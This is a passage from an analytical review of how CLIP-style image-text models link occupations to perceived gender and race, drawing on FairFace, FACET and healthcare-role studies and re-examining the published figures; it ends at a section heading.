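The Congress test covers a few hundred people with one job. Searches over FairFace use far more faces and show the difference between care jobs and prestige jobs more clearly.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared occupations with other words, such as those for behaviour, politics and religion. Occupations produced by far the largest gender skew, but part of the gap may come from the wording. The team put adjectives into phrases like "a photo of an ambitious person", while job titles stood alone, as in "a photo of a nurse". The shared word "person" may make the adjective searches more alike and so less skewed. The team used the same template for jobs and political nouns such as "communist", so that comparison is fairer.

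The team's skew score does not show which gender a job favours. For that, the best source is the table of 33 healthcare roles that Siddiqui and colleagues published. These are some of its results, averaged over four models:

| Role | Men among the top 100 faces |
|---|---|
| Nursing assistant | 1.75% |
| Nurse | 4.25% |
| Midwife | 5.75% |
| Hospital receptionist | 9.5% |
| Speech therapist | 20.5% |
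| Medical records clerk | 27.5% |
| Dermatologist | 49% |
| Pathologist | 49.5% |
| Surgeon | 67.75% |
| Hospital cleaner | 77.75% |
| Cardiologist | 82.25% |
| Hospital guard | 83.25% |
| Psychiatrist | 85.5% |
| Ambulance driver | 91% |

The three nursing roles average 4% male, and the 14 kinds of physician average 65%. The FairFace gallery is about 53% male, so the nursing roles are 49 points below the gallery's share and the physicians are 12 points above it. In these results, the link between nursing and women is about four times as large as the link between medicine and men.

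The models linked "nurse" to women much more consistently than they linked physicians to men. No model returned more than 10% men for "nurse", but the results for physicians varied widely. OpenAI's two models returned 93% men for "cardiologist", which implies an average of about 72% for the two OpenCLIP models. OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 returned 51% men for "surgeon". Results for "gynecologist/obstetrician" ranged from 24% to 67% men, and those for "dermatologist" varied even more.

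Differences in training data cannot explain all of this variation. OpenAI trained ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on the same image-text pairs, and the models differ mainly in patch size. Yet for "dermatologist", ViT-B/16 returned 78% men and ViT-B/32 returned 24%. Anyone who had tested only one model would have reported a clear stereotype, and its direction would have depended on which model they chose.

The models also differ in how many men they return overall:

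| Model | Men across all 33 roles |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 56.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 52.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 63.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 39.0% |

The average of the four is almost exactly the gallery's 53%. So the models don't favour men for hospital work overall, but they assign some roles mostly to men and others mostly to women.

A high skew score can reflect a skew toward women as well as toward men. Hamidieh and colleagues found OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 the most gender-skewed of their four models, but in the healthcare test the same type of model returned mostly women. Only eight of the 33 roles reached 60% men, compared with 21 for ViT-L/14. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute ViT-H/14's low overall share of men to a few professions with very high shares of women.

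### Is prestige the right description?

Prestige does not seem to explain the pattern in the healthcare table. Of the eight roles with the highest shares of men, four are physicians (psychiatrist, cardiologist, neurologist and orthopedic surgeon). The other four are ambulance driver, guard, cleaner and paramedic.

Prestige doesn't predict well whether a job comes out mostly male or mostly female. Guards and receptionists have roughly similar standing in a hospital, but guards came out 83% male and receptionists 9.5%. Guards and cardiologists are far apart in pay and training, but their shares of men differ by only one percentage point. Speech and occupational therapists need professional training, yet both came out more than three-quarters female.

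"Care" is also too narrow a label for the jobs linked to women, because it leaves out office work. The models linked women to receptionist and medical records clerk jobs, which involve more clerical work than patient care.

The gender make-up of the actual workforce fits the pattern better. Nursing and reception work employ mostly women in the United States and many other countries, while guarding and driving employ mostly men. In *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) compared this explanation with one based on pay. They collected 1,260 pictures by searching Google Images for "man" and "woman" in the languages of nine world regions, then had CLIP's ViT-B/32 choose the best match from 100 job titles for each picture.

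The most frequent title for men was "chief executive officer", followed by "musician" and "hairdresser". "Engineer", "doctor" and "judge" were also in the top ten. The list for women began with "beautician" and "housekeeper", which together made up 43% of all predictions, and also included "secretary" and "nurse". "Judge" was associated with men here but with women in the Congress test, so the association depends on the pictures, the competing labels or the version of CLIP.

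The team then scored job titles by how much closer they lay to words such as "he" and "father" than to words such as "she" and "mother". Jobs with higher scores tended to have higher US salaries (a correlation of 0.68) and lower shares of women (a correlation of −0.78). A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none. The score uses only CLIP's text encoder and no faces, so it shows that the pattern exists in the text encoder alone.

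Both explanations find support in those numbers, and they overlap, because jobs with more women tend to pay less. A partial correlation can separate them by asking how strongly salary goes with CLIP's score among jobs with the same share of women:

$$r_{bs\cdot w}=\frac{r_{bs}-r_{bw}\,r_{sw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{bw}^2)(1-r_{sw}^2)}}$$

Here $b$ is CLIP's score, $s$ is salary and $w$ is women's share of the workforce. The team did not publish $r_{sw}$, the correlation between salary and women's share, so the answer depends on an assumption:

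| Assumed correlation between salary and women's share | Salary, with women's share held fixed | Women's share, with salary held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.54 | −0.69 |
| −0.8 | 0.15 | −0.54 |

Workforce composition is the stronger predictor in both cases. Salary may still have some predictive value of its own, especially if the two overlap only modestly, so the data don't rule out a separate effect of status.

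The job titles CLIP had picked for women were closer on average to the female words, while those it had picked for men were about neutral. This matches the healthcare results, where the female links were stronger. The exact values deserve little weight because the paper gives the overall effect size for occupations as 1.96 in its text but 1.47 in its table.

Image generators also reflect the gender makeup of the workforce. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.89 between the share of men in generated pictures of 75 professions and the share of men in those professions worldwide.

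But the makeup of the workforce does not fully explain these results. According to the US labour statistics in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), 46% of cleaners are women, so a search for "hospital cleaner" that matched the workforce would return about 54% men, assuming that hospitals resemble other workplaces. The four models returned 78% men on average. Ranking can turn a slight lean into a large one, which may explain the size of that gap, but it can't explain a lean opposite to the workforce's. Most paediatricians in the United States are women, yet the models returned 59% men, slightly above the share of men in the gallery.

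Age may also affect some roles, if most of the gallery's older faces are men, but it does not explain the overall pattern. Psychiatrist and guard had high shares of older faces. Speech therapist had the highest share, at 35%, yet four-fifths of its faces were women.

The evidence for the prestige account is strongest for business leaders. "Executive" went to men in the Congress test, "chief executive officer" was the top title for men in the nine-region pictures, and a search for "CEO" by Hamidieh and colleagues returned mostly men. Because these tests used different pictures and methods, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single result. But men hold most such posts, so the workforce account predicts the same result. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need prestigious jobs that women dominate and low-status jobs that men dominate. The guards and ambulance drivers are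 examples of the second kind, and the results for them support the workforce account.

### Does the link hold across regions?

Most face galleries provide little evidence about whether a stereotype holds for people in different parts of the world. To test this, *Gender Bias in Multimodal Models* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023) compared pictures from the same nine regions with five male-dominated jobs (carpenter, mechanic, mason, architect and mathematician) and five female-dominated ones (midwife, librarian, housekeeper, dancer and teacher). Three of the five male-dominated jobs are manual trades, so the test concerns the gender of the workforce rather than prestige.

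The team reported that gender bias was lowest in Europe and North America and highest in regions with less equality between men and women. Its measure of bias correlated at −0.78 with the Global Gender Gap Index, which gives higher scores to more equal countries. However, the bias measure does not capture stereotypes.

The figures for North America show why. Each number below is the sum of the average cosine similarities for five jobs:

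| | Male-dominated jobs | Female-dominated jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of men | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Pictures of women | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.88 |

Men's pictures were closer to the male-dominated jobs, and women's were closer to the female-dominated ones. The published "gender difference" is the gap between the two totals. It is only 0.02, which looks like almost no bias, because adding the two columns makes these opposite differences nearly cancel out.

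A better measure is how much more the men's pictures favour the male-dominated jobs than the women's pictures do. For North America, that is (1.00 − 0.90) − (0.91 − 0.97) = 0.16. The same calculation for every region gives a different ranking:

| Region | Published gender difference | Stereotype contrast |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| South Asia | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Latin America | 0.04 | 0.14 |
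| West Asia and North Africa | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Western Europe | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Southeast Asia | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| East Asia | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Rounding in the published figures could change each contrast by up to 0.02, so the order of the top four is uncertain. But North America is clearly not among the least stereotyped regions, which removes the main support for the claim that CLIP's job stereotypes are weaker in more equal societies.

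The contrast is positive in all nine regions, as expected from the stereotype, but it is small in East and Southeast Asia. Each region has 70 pictures per gender, taken from Google's search results, so the differences between regions may reflect clothing and photographic style as much as anything about the people.

### A study with contradictory results

Konavoor and colleagues seem to provide the broadest support for the common claim. In all four encoders they tested, the gender difference was about twice what random groupings of the faces produced. The ratio was highest for ViT-B/32 and lowest for RN101, which has an older design.

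The results by type of work are much harder to accept. A positive score means that a category lies closer to men's faces:

| Category | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Is the average inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional labour | −0.178 | −0.674 to −0.104 | Yes |
| Cognitive labour | −0.410 | −0.184 to −0.008 | No |
| Domestic labour | 1.180 | 0.097 to 0.080 | No |
| Technical labour | −0.898 | −0.012 to 0.080 | No |
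| Professional roles | 0.835 | −0.284 to 0.110 | No |
| Physical labour | 0.297 | 0.034 to 0.208 | No |

Only one interval contains its own average, and the one for domestic labour lists the larger number first. The intervals for technical labour and professional roles include zero, so by that standard neither category has a clear link to men or women.

The averages are also too large to be differences between cosine similarities. In the nine-region test, the sums for five jobs were close to 1, so a typical similarity was about 0.2. Similarities of that size cannot differ by 1.18. The team may have rescaled the scores without explaining how, or the table may contain errors.

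The directions conflict with other results in the same paper. The male-leaning domestic category includes "childcare provider", and the female-leaning technical category includes "mechanical engineer". Yet the phrases ViT-L/14 associates most with men include "engineer", and those ViT-B/32 associates most with women include "caregiver". A category's average can differ from its most extreme members, but a complete reversal is hard to explain that way. The number of phrases is also uncertain, since the abstract mentions 150 and a table lists 320.

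The category averages are therefore unusable until someone reruns the analysis. The lists of extreme phrases are more plausible because they agree with other studies. Most of the 12 male-side examples published for the four encoders are physical or manual jobs, such as firefighter, carpenter, mechanic and soldier. Only "CEO", "pilot" and "engineer" (which appears twice) count as prestige jobs. Ten of the 12 female-side examples involve care, counselling or teaching, and the other two are librarian and receptionist. But these lists come from the same analysis as the faulty table, so they add little independent evidence.

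### Other training sets and newer encoders

The audits so far mostly concern OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) extends the comparison to DataComp, another collection of image-text pairs from the web. The study searched FairFace with job titles in four short templates and measured MaxSkew among the top 900 faces. The table also gives the share of the larger gender that each score would imply for a single job, assuming a 50/50 baseline and scores multiplied by 100:

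| Encoder | Training data | Gender MaxSkew | Implied share of the larger gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 41.24 | 76% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 21.35 | 62% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 40.19 | 75% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION | 43.55 | 77% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 34.7 | 71% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION | 43.02 | 77% |

The LAION model is more skewed than OpenAI's for both encoder designs available in the two versions. That supports the finding by Hamidieh and colleagues that OpenCLIP had the stronger gender skew, and it rules out encoder size as an explanation. The DataComp model has about half the skew of OpenAI's model with the same design. Training on web pictures therefore does not have to produce strong gender sorting, although the DataComp model still has a clear skew.

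Adding more training data does not seem to weaken the link between gender and occupation. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Google researchers trained SigLIP models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion examples from the web with minimal filtering. They had the models choose between paired labels for FairFace photographs, such as "nurse" or "doctor", "secretary" or "manager", and "receptionist" or "executive". The link between gender and the choice of label was no weaker at 100 billion examples than at 10 billion.

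Forced choices like these can't show which half of the pair causes the skew. If a model linked "nurse" to women and had no gender link for "doctor", it would still choose "doctor" more often for men, because "nurse" would fit them less well. Each pair also combines a lower-status job associated with women and a higher-status one associated with men. (One pair, "housekeeper" and "homeowner", includes only one job.) The test shows that the stereotype also appears in a newer family of models, but it cannot separate the effect of prestige from that of the workforce's gender make-up.

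Longer training may make the problem worse. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) measured the gap between men and women in how likely a model was to assign each occupation, then averaged the size of the gap over all occupations, regardless of its direction. In models trained on unbalanced data, the average gap grew as training continued, probably because a model learns more of the patterns in its data, including the gendered ones, the longer it trains.

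Google's scaling experiment also found a general preference for men that has nothing to do with jobs. When the models labeled random ImageNet pictures "male" or "female", they chose "male" for about 85%. ImageNet consists largely of objects and animals, so most of those pictures give no reason to choose either label. This preference could make many jobs look male at once, and researchers who tested only prestigious jobs might mistake it for a link between prestige and men. Care jobs provide a useful check because a general preference for men would make them look more male too.

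Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four chat-type models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. When pressed for an answer, the models defaulted to male, even for jobs with a strong female stereotype, but their internal representations of the same pictures often leaned female. This suggests that a chat model's answers can hide a link between care jobs and women that a direct comparison of embeddings would reveal.

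Researchers studying the encoders themselves have been slower to move on from the original CLIP. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) still used ViT-L/14, the design OpenAI had used in its Congress test five years earlier. The results for SigLIP come from models trained on raw web data, so they may not apply to SigLIP 2, whose developers filtered its training data to weaken such associations. A table of men's shares for individual jobs, like the one for healthcare roles, would show whether the filtering worked equally well for nurses, guards and surgeons.

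## Are prestige jobs tied to white people?

Some prestige jobs are tied to white people in these models, but not all. OpenCLIP returns mostly white men for "CEO", and "attorney" lies closer to white faces than any other job in one long list. Medicine is an exception, because CLIP-style models return more Indian faces than white ones for most kinds of doctor. Black faces, however, turn up far more often for nursing and hospital support work than for any kind of doctor.

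### Chief executives, attorneys and maids

The best evidence for this link comes from Hamidieh and colleagues, who searched FairFace with OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 and broke down the top 100 faces by race and gender together. "CEO" returned mostly white men, "farmer" returned Indian men, and "maid" returned women of colour more often than white women. For "homemaker", more than half of the faces were Indian women, who would make up about 7% of the gallery if all the groups were the same size. Apart from "CEO", the jobs in this comparison returned few white faces.

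The team also used its association score, C-ASC, to find the job that lies closest to each group's photographs. These are the results for five of the seven groups:

| Perceived race | Closest job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| White | Attorney | 0.87 |
| East Asian | Pianist | 0.50 |
| Black | Porter | 0.48 |
| Middle Eastern | Historian | 0.44 |
| Latino | Counselor | 0.25 |

The scores are in standard deviations. If the similarities follow bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.87 means a search for "attorney" would return about 80 white faces in the top 100, although only 19% of the faces in the gallery are white. On the same assumption, "porter" would return about 45 Black faces.

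Attorney and porter contrast sharply, but each is the most extreme of about 165 occupation words, so neither is typical. The scores also don't separate white people from everyone else, because pianist, historian and counselor are skilled occupations too. Black people are the only group in the table whose closest job is low-paid manual work. That result needs some caution because "porter" is also a beer and a common surname, and web captions used to train the model include all three meanings.

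Across the whole word list, racial skew was largest for words about religion, politics and education, not jobs. Of the four models tested, OpenCLIP had the least racial skew but the most gender skew. A model can therefore link "CEO" strongly with white men even if it links most words with race only weakly.

### Doctors are more often Indian than white

Siddiqui and colleagues ran the same kind of search for 33 healthcare roles, and their results for doctors contradict the common claim. Averaged over four models, white faces made up 12.75% of the results for "surgeon" and 8.75% for "general practitioner", below the 14.3% that an equal split among the seven groups would give. Indian faces made up 32.5% and 36.75%.

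The size of the shortfall in white faces depends on the baseline. For "surgeon", 51 of the 400 faces that the four models returned were white (12.75%), only six fewer than if each racial group had an equal share. But FairFace's training set is 19.1% white, so a search that ignored the phrase would return about 76 white faces.

The choice of baseline matters more when counting roles. With a baseline of 14.3%, the share of white faces is above it for eight of the 14 kinds of physician, which would give the claim moderate support. With a baseline of 19.1%, only psychiatrist (28%) and dermatologist (19.5%) are above it. Among all 33 roles, the only others above 19.1% are speech therapist (29.75%), paramedic (22.5%) and emergency medical technician (22.5%). These five jobs have little in common in pay or standing.

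Age might partly explain why "psychiatrist" and "speech therapist" returned the most white faces, since they also returned the most faces aged 50 or over. But age can't be the whole explanation, because "hospital guard" returned almost as many older faces as "psychiatrist", and only 8% of its faces were white.

Indian faces ranked first for 13 of the 14 physician roles, but they also ranked first for ward attendant (31.75%), ambulance driver (30.75%) and hospital cleaner (21.25%). The homemakers and farmers in the OpenCLIP test were mostly Indian as well, so these results don't show a simple link between Indian people and prestige.

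### A racial ranking, but not the usual one

Averaging the published shares by type of role shows how the racial mix changes between doctors and the people who work under them:

| Perceived race | 14 physician roles | 3 nursing roles | 6 administration and support roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 28.8% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| Latino | 17.9% | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| White | 15.7% | 8.5% | 9.8% |
| East Asian | 11.9% | 10.8% | 16.3% |
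| Middle Eastern | 10.2% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.6% | 12.4% | 15.5% |
| Black | 7.0% | 26.9% | 16.9% |

The share of Black faces changes the most and is almost four times as high for nursing roles as for physicians. It is below 14.3% for every physician role, ranging from 3.25% for dermatologist to 12% for gynecologist/obstetrician, but above that level for all three nursing roles (20.75% for nurse, 21.25% for nursing assistant and 38.75% for midwife).

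Black faces exceed an equal share in only eight of the 33 roles. Besides the nursing roles, these are ward attendant, medical records clerk, hospital cleaner, hospital guard and cafeteria worker. None requires a medical degree, and most pay much less than a physician's job. These results therefore show a racial ranking of jobs, with Black people at the bottom. Indian people are at the top, whereas the common claim puts white people there.

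The claim holds in a weaker sense, since white faces are nearly twice as common for physicians as for nursing roles, though they fall short of their share of the gallery in both. A study that compared only white and Black faces would find the familiar stereotype, because white faces outnumber Black ones by more than two to one for physicians, and Black faces outnumber white ones by about three to one for nursing.

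The high share of Black faces for nursing roles can't be just a by-product of returning women. Those roles returned almost only women, so their racial mix depends on which women are in the gallery. But "hospital receptionist" also returned mostly women (90.5%), and only 11.25% of its faces were Black. "Hospital cleaner" returned a higher share of Black faces, 18.25%, even though 77.75% of its results were men.

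The ranking has exceptions. "Paramedic" (5%) and "ambulance driver" (5.75%) returned fewer Black faces than most physician roles, though neither job has a physician's status. The 14 physician roles are also not independent evidence, because similar terms such as "cardiologist", "radiologist" and "oncologist" may well return many of the same photographs.

#### Race and gender together

Some stereotypes apply to a combination of race and gender, such as Black women, and counting race and gender separately can hide them. Siddiqui and colleagues report that associations of Black women with midwifery and white women with speech therapy recurred across models. CLIP's ViT-B/16 often returned Southeast Asian women for "occupational therapist".

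The separate race and gender totals still limit how common each combination can be. For "midwife", 38.75% of the faces were Black and 5.75% were men, so at least 33% must have been Black women, even if every man was Black. In a gallery with equal groups, Black women would make up about 7%. The midwife result is among the strongest race-by-gender results for any job, and it links Black women to skilled care work.

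The same calculation makes the paper's title, *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, look exaggerated. Indian faces were 32.5% of the results for "surgeon", so Indian men were at most about a third of them on average. White women were at most 29.75% of the results for "speech therapist". Neither group was a majority, though each may have been the most common combination of race and gender for its job.

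#### How stable the leading group is

The leading race often changed from model to model. Indian faces led for 28 of the 33 roles in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, 18 in CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 14 in CLIP's ViT-B/32. In OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, Latino faces led for 12 roles, Indian faces for nine and Black faces for seven. For occupational therapist, radiology technician and hospital cleaner, a different race led in each of the four models.

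Some of these changes mean little, since chance alone would give the leading group 19 or 20 faces out of 100. In the averages for "occupational therapist", the leading group has just 16.75%, so a change of leader there may be noise. The averages for "surgeon" and "midwife" are much too lopsided to be noise.

ViT-L/14 ranks Indian faces first for surgeons, cleaners and nearly every other job, so the cause may be something that all the phrases share, such as the template or the hospital setting. Testing a neutral phrase, such as "photo of a person", would show how many Indian faces the model returns when no job is named.

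### Where the "white men" claim comes from

Siddiqui and colleagues make the claim about white men in both their review of earlier work and their discussion, each time citing Konavoor and colleagues, whose photographs had no race labels. In their introduction, Konavoor and colleagues mention other demographic groups only as a possible extension of the method.

The discussion then says that the healthcare results confirm these broader patterns, giving male physicians and female nurses as examples. These examples fit the gender half of the claim, but the study's own results on race contradict the other half for most physician roles. Neither study made the racial finding that a reader would take from the citation or the summary.

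Siddiqui and colleagues report that *Racial and gender stereotypes encoded into CLIP*, a short paper by Baherwani and Vincent (2024), used FairFace and found that race and gender strongly influence how CLIP interprets demeanour and intelligence. As described, this finding concerns character traits rather than jobs, though a model that links intelligence to one group might also link that group to jobs that seem to require it.

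Hamidieh and colleagues report a link between "CEO" and white men, so their paper would have been a sounder citation for that part of the claim, though not for "doctor". Siddiqui and colleagues already cite it for the link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern men.

### Six photographs at a time

The blog post *Gender & Race Bias In Multimodal Image Embedding Models* makes the claim about doctors and CEOs directly. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world and published the post, tested CLIP with one photograph for each combination of two genders and three groups: white, Hispanic and Black.

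All six people in the "doctor" test had folded arms, a white coat and a stethoscope. CLIP ranked the white man first, followed by the white woman, the Hispanic man, the Hispanic woman, the Black man and the Black woman. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of producing this exact order. The result is therefore more striking than the tiny sample suggests, provided that the author fixed the photographs and the query in advance.

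The test is weak because it uses only one picture for each group. The photographs came from different stock libraries and websites, so lighting, cropping and quality could vary along with race. The author also tried other words with the same six photographs, and "competent" produced exactly the same order as "doctor". CLIP may link both words to white men, or the white man's photograph may simply match almost any short phrase better than the others do. Testing a phrase unrelated to status would help distinguish these explanations. Repeating the search with other words doesn't add independent evidence, because any quirk of the photographs carries over.

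The "ceo" test is weaker still. It used six photographs of well-known chief executives, found by searching for their names. All three men ranked above the women, and within each gender the order was white, Hispanic, Black. CLIP's training data may well have included news photographs of these people captioned "CEO", so the ranking could reflect how often the press pictured each of them. Changing the query to "empathetic ceo" moved women to the top, although the white man still ranked above the Black woman.

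According to the GDELT Project post, its test can't isolate the effects of race and gender. The test also included no Indian or East Asian people, so it could not have shown Indian people ranking first. For the groups it did include, the results partly match those of the healthcare study, with Black people ranking last for "doctor" in both. But in the healthcare study, Latino faces were more common than white ones for physicians (17.9% against 15.7%), although the gallery contains more white faces.

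### Whom CLIP treats as American

Another possible explanation for a link between white people and certain jobs is that CLIP treats white people as the default in an American setting. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested part of this idea using the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 photographs of volunteers recruited in the United States. Each person stated their own race or ethnicity, posed against a white background and filled the same part of the frame. This avoids two problems with FairFace, where strangers guessed the labels and backgrounds vary with the country.

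In one test, the pair compared each face with eight in-group words, such as "we", "our" and "us", and eight out-group words, such as "they" and "them". For a face $x$, in-group words $A$ and out-group words $B$, the score is

$$s(x)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(x,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(x,b)$$

The higher a face's score, the closer it is to "we" relative to "they". The effect size $d$ is the average score of white faces minus that of another group, divided by the spread, much as in C-ASC.

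For CLIP's ViT-B/32, $d$ was 0.46 against Asian faces and 0.45 against Latino faces, both close to a medium effect by the usual convention. Against Black faces it was −0.01, or almost no difference. White faces were closer to the phrase "a photo of someone who is patriotic" than all three groups were, with effects of 0.28 against Asian faces, 0.52 against Black faces and 0.62 against Latino faces.

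CLIP links white people to American identity, but the size of the link depends on the wording and on the group they are compared with. White faces were further than the others from a phrase about treating people of all races and backgrounds equally, so the link is not a general preference for white faces in favourable phrases.

The paper's most dramatic figures come from BLIP, a model that can generate text and so, unlike CLIP, can answer questions by itself. BLIP answered yes to "Is this person an American?" for 97% of white people and 3% of Asian people.

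The pair also had CLIP search equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white faces for "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" each US state. The results followed census figures fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 for white residents and 0.90 for Black residents. White faces were less common in the results than white people are in the states, but this is compatible with the link to American identity. Because the groups were equal, a phrase that made no difference would return 25% white faces, far below the white share of most states, so even a model with a real but imperfect link would return a smaller share of white faces than the census figures.

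Wolfe and Caliskan did not test any jobs. Their results suggest a possible reason why CLIP places white faces near "attorney", a mainly American word for a lawyer, but don't show that this is the actual reason.

### Why do the results conflict?

Differences in job titles most likely explain why Hamidieh and colleagues and Siddiqui and colleagues got different results. Both searched FairFace for the top 100 faces with nearly identical templates, and both included an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, so neither the gallery nor the type of model can account for the difference. In the first study, this type of model returned mostly white men for "CEO". In the second, Indian, Latino and Black faces led for 28 of the 33 roles, so white faces led for at most five.

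"Prestige" may then be too broad a category. Business, law and medicine all have high status, but online photographs of them come from different places and show different people. Many doctors in Britain and the United States are of Indian descent, and India also has a very large medical profession whose members write about it in English. Photographs of American attorneys probably show Indian people far less often than photographs of doctors do.

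The variety of English a title comes from could matter for the same reason. "General practitioner" is more common in British and Indian English than in American English, and it returned the highest share of Indian faces of any role. "Ward attendant", a title familiar in South Asian hospitals, returned 31.75%, while "cafeteria worker" and "medical records clerk", which sound American, returned 7.25% and 5.5%. But "anesthesiologist" is the American term for the British "anaesthetist", and 31.5% of its faces were Indian. The explanation fits several roles but fails for at least one, so it needs a direct test with paired titles such as "attorney" and "solicitor".

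The leading race also changes between models, so it is risky to treat the "CEO" result from one OpenCLIP model as a fact about CLIP-style models in general. Training data may partly explain these differences. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) identifies it as a predictor of bias in such encoders.

FairFace's Indian and white photos may also differ in clothing and setting, which could explain some of the Indian lead. Searching the Chicago photos for the same job titles would remove most of those differences, but that collection has only four groups and no separate Indian one.

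Sampling FairFace evenly would remove the need to choose between an equal share (14.3%) and the gallery share (19.1%) as the baseline for white faces, because the two would be the same. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) sampled 30 people over the age of 20 for each combination of race and gender, for a total of 420 faces. Even sampling would not remove differences in clothing or background. A top 100 would also include almost a quarter of the 420 faces, so a smaller cut-off or an average over each group would work better.

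Hamidieh and colleagues' word list already contains "CEO", "executive", "judge", "lawyer", "surgeon", "physician" and "dentist", along with "maid", "janitor" and "porter". A table of racial shares for those words, computed with several models on one evenly sampled gallery, would show whether white faces have the largest share for prestigious jobs in general or mainly for those in business and law.

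## Does the link persist when the photo shows the job?

Clothes, tools and setting weaken the link between jobs and gender but do not remove it. The stereotype stays strong where two jobs look alike, as with doctors and nurses. It also affects pictures of two people, because CLIP-style models can barely distinguish the person doing the work from the other person. With one person in the picture, visible gender usually outweighs the gender suggested by the job title. The evidence on race is more limited and comes from generated images.

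### People photographed at work

The main collection of real photographs for this purpose is FACET (Fairness in Computer Vision Evaluation), which Meta released in 2023. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) gathered 31,702 photographs of 49,551 people in 52 classes, most of them jobs and the rest sports or pastimes. They found candidate pictures through captions because an image classifier could have biased the selection. Trained annotators in six countries then chose a class for each person and recorded perceived gender, age and skin tone. They did not record race, so researchers cannot use FACET to test the link between jobs and perceived race.

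The team gave CLIP's ViT-B/32 the photographs with only one person and had it choose among the class names. For each class they computed recall, the percentage of pictures that got the correct label, separately for men and women. These are some of the largest gaps, in percentage points:

| Class | Higher recall for | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer | Women | 21.7 |
| Retailer | Women | 17.0 |
| Gardener | Men | 16.4 |
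| Reporter | Women | 16.0 |
| Craftsman | Men | 13.6 |
| Nurse | Women | 12.9 |
| Laborer | Men | 10.3 |
| Waiter | Men | 8.3 |
| Hairdresser | Women | 5.2 |
| Lawman | Men | 1.4 |

Most of the classes where men have the advantage are manual jobs, much as in the face-only tests. "Lawman" has a tiny gap despite its gendered name, perhaps because a police uniform makes the job obvious. "Doctor" is not among the ten largest gaps for either gender, so men's advantage there was at most 1.4 points, unless the class had too few usable photographs.

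A model can have higher recall for one group because it applies a label to that group more readily, even if it is no better at recognizing the job in that group's pictures. If it applies "retailer" more readily to women, it will find more of the women who are retailers and also mislabel more of those who aren't. FACET shows both effects for that class.

Larger encoders have not closed the gaps. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, measured an average gap of 8.9 points for CLIP's ViT-L/14, and 49.8 points in the worst class. The average counts gaps in either direction as positive, so chance alone would keep it above zero.

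#### Doctors and nurses

The clearest failure appears in the baseline results of *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, which used a LAION-trained ViT-L/14 and 42 of the FACET classes. In 19 of them, the model's labels differed by gender more than chance would explain. The two medical classes came out like this:

| Person in the photograph | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "nurse" |
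|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Female doctor | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Male nurse | 20.1% | 44.9% |
| Female nurse | 3.1% | 83.1% |

The model labeled male nurses "doctor" more often than it did female doctors. The person's gender changed how often the model chose "nurse" by 38 or 39 points, while the person's job changed it by only about five. The model also labeled 28.6% of older nurses "doctor", compared with 4.3% of young ones.

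The photographs may not show which job the person has. When someone in scrubs could be either a doctor or a nurse, Gustafson and colleagues let annotators give both classes and accepted both as correct. That may be one reason "doctor" had no large gap in 2023. The 2026 test used 25,416 photographs, more than the roughly 21,000 with a single annotated person, so "nurse" may sometimes have been a fair label for someone else in the picture. Neither point explains why women got the label "nurse" twice as often as men.

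FACET's pictures show real work in real settings, but the men and women in them differ in more than gender. Female doctors may wear scrubs more often and white coats less often than male doctors. Annotators also judged people's jobs from their appearance. If they tended to take women in scrubs for nurses, the women they labelled as doctors would have shown unusually clear signs of the job, and the true bias would be larger than the table shows.

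#### When the evidence is harder to see on one gender

A model can only use a tie or a tool as evidence of someone's job if it recognises the object. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested recognition of 408 kinds of object in 25,215 everyday photographs from the Visual Genome collection. CLIP's ViT-B/32 identified neckties more reliably in pictures of men than in pictures of women. For 20 kinds of object, the gap between men and women exceeded five points in the same direction in both Visual Genome and a second collection, COCO. Averaging over all the objects hid these differences, because some favoured men and others favoured women.

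Some of the gaps come from the labels. Visual Genome's annotators had tagged halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as neckties, and a model that recognizes only ordinary neckties will miss them. Other objects, including hair, are more prominent in pictures of one gender. The test covers objects rather than jobs, so it shows only that a model may detect the evidence for a job less reliably for one gender.

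### Choosing "his" or "her"

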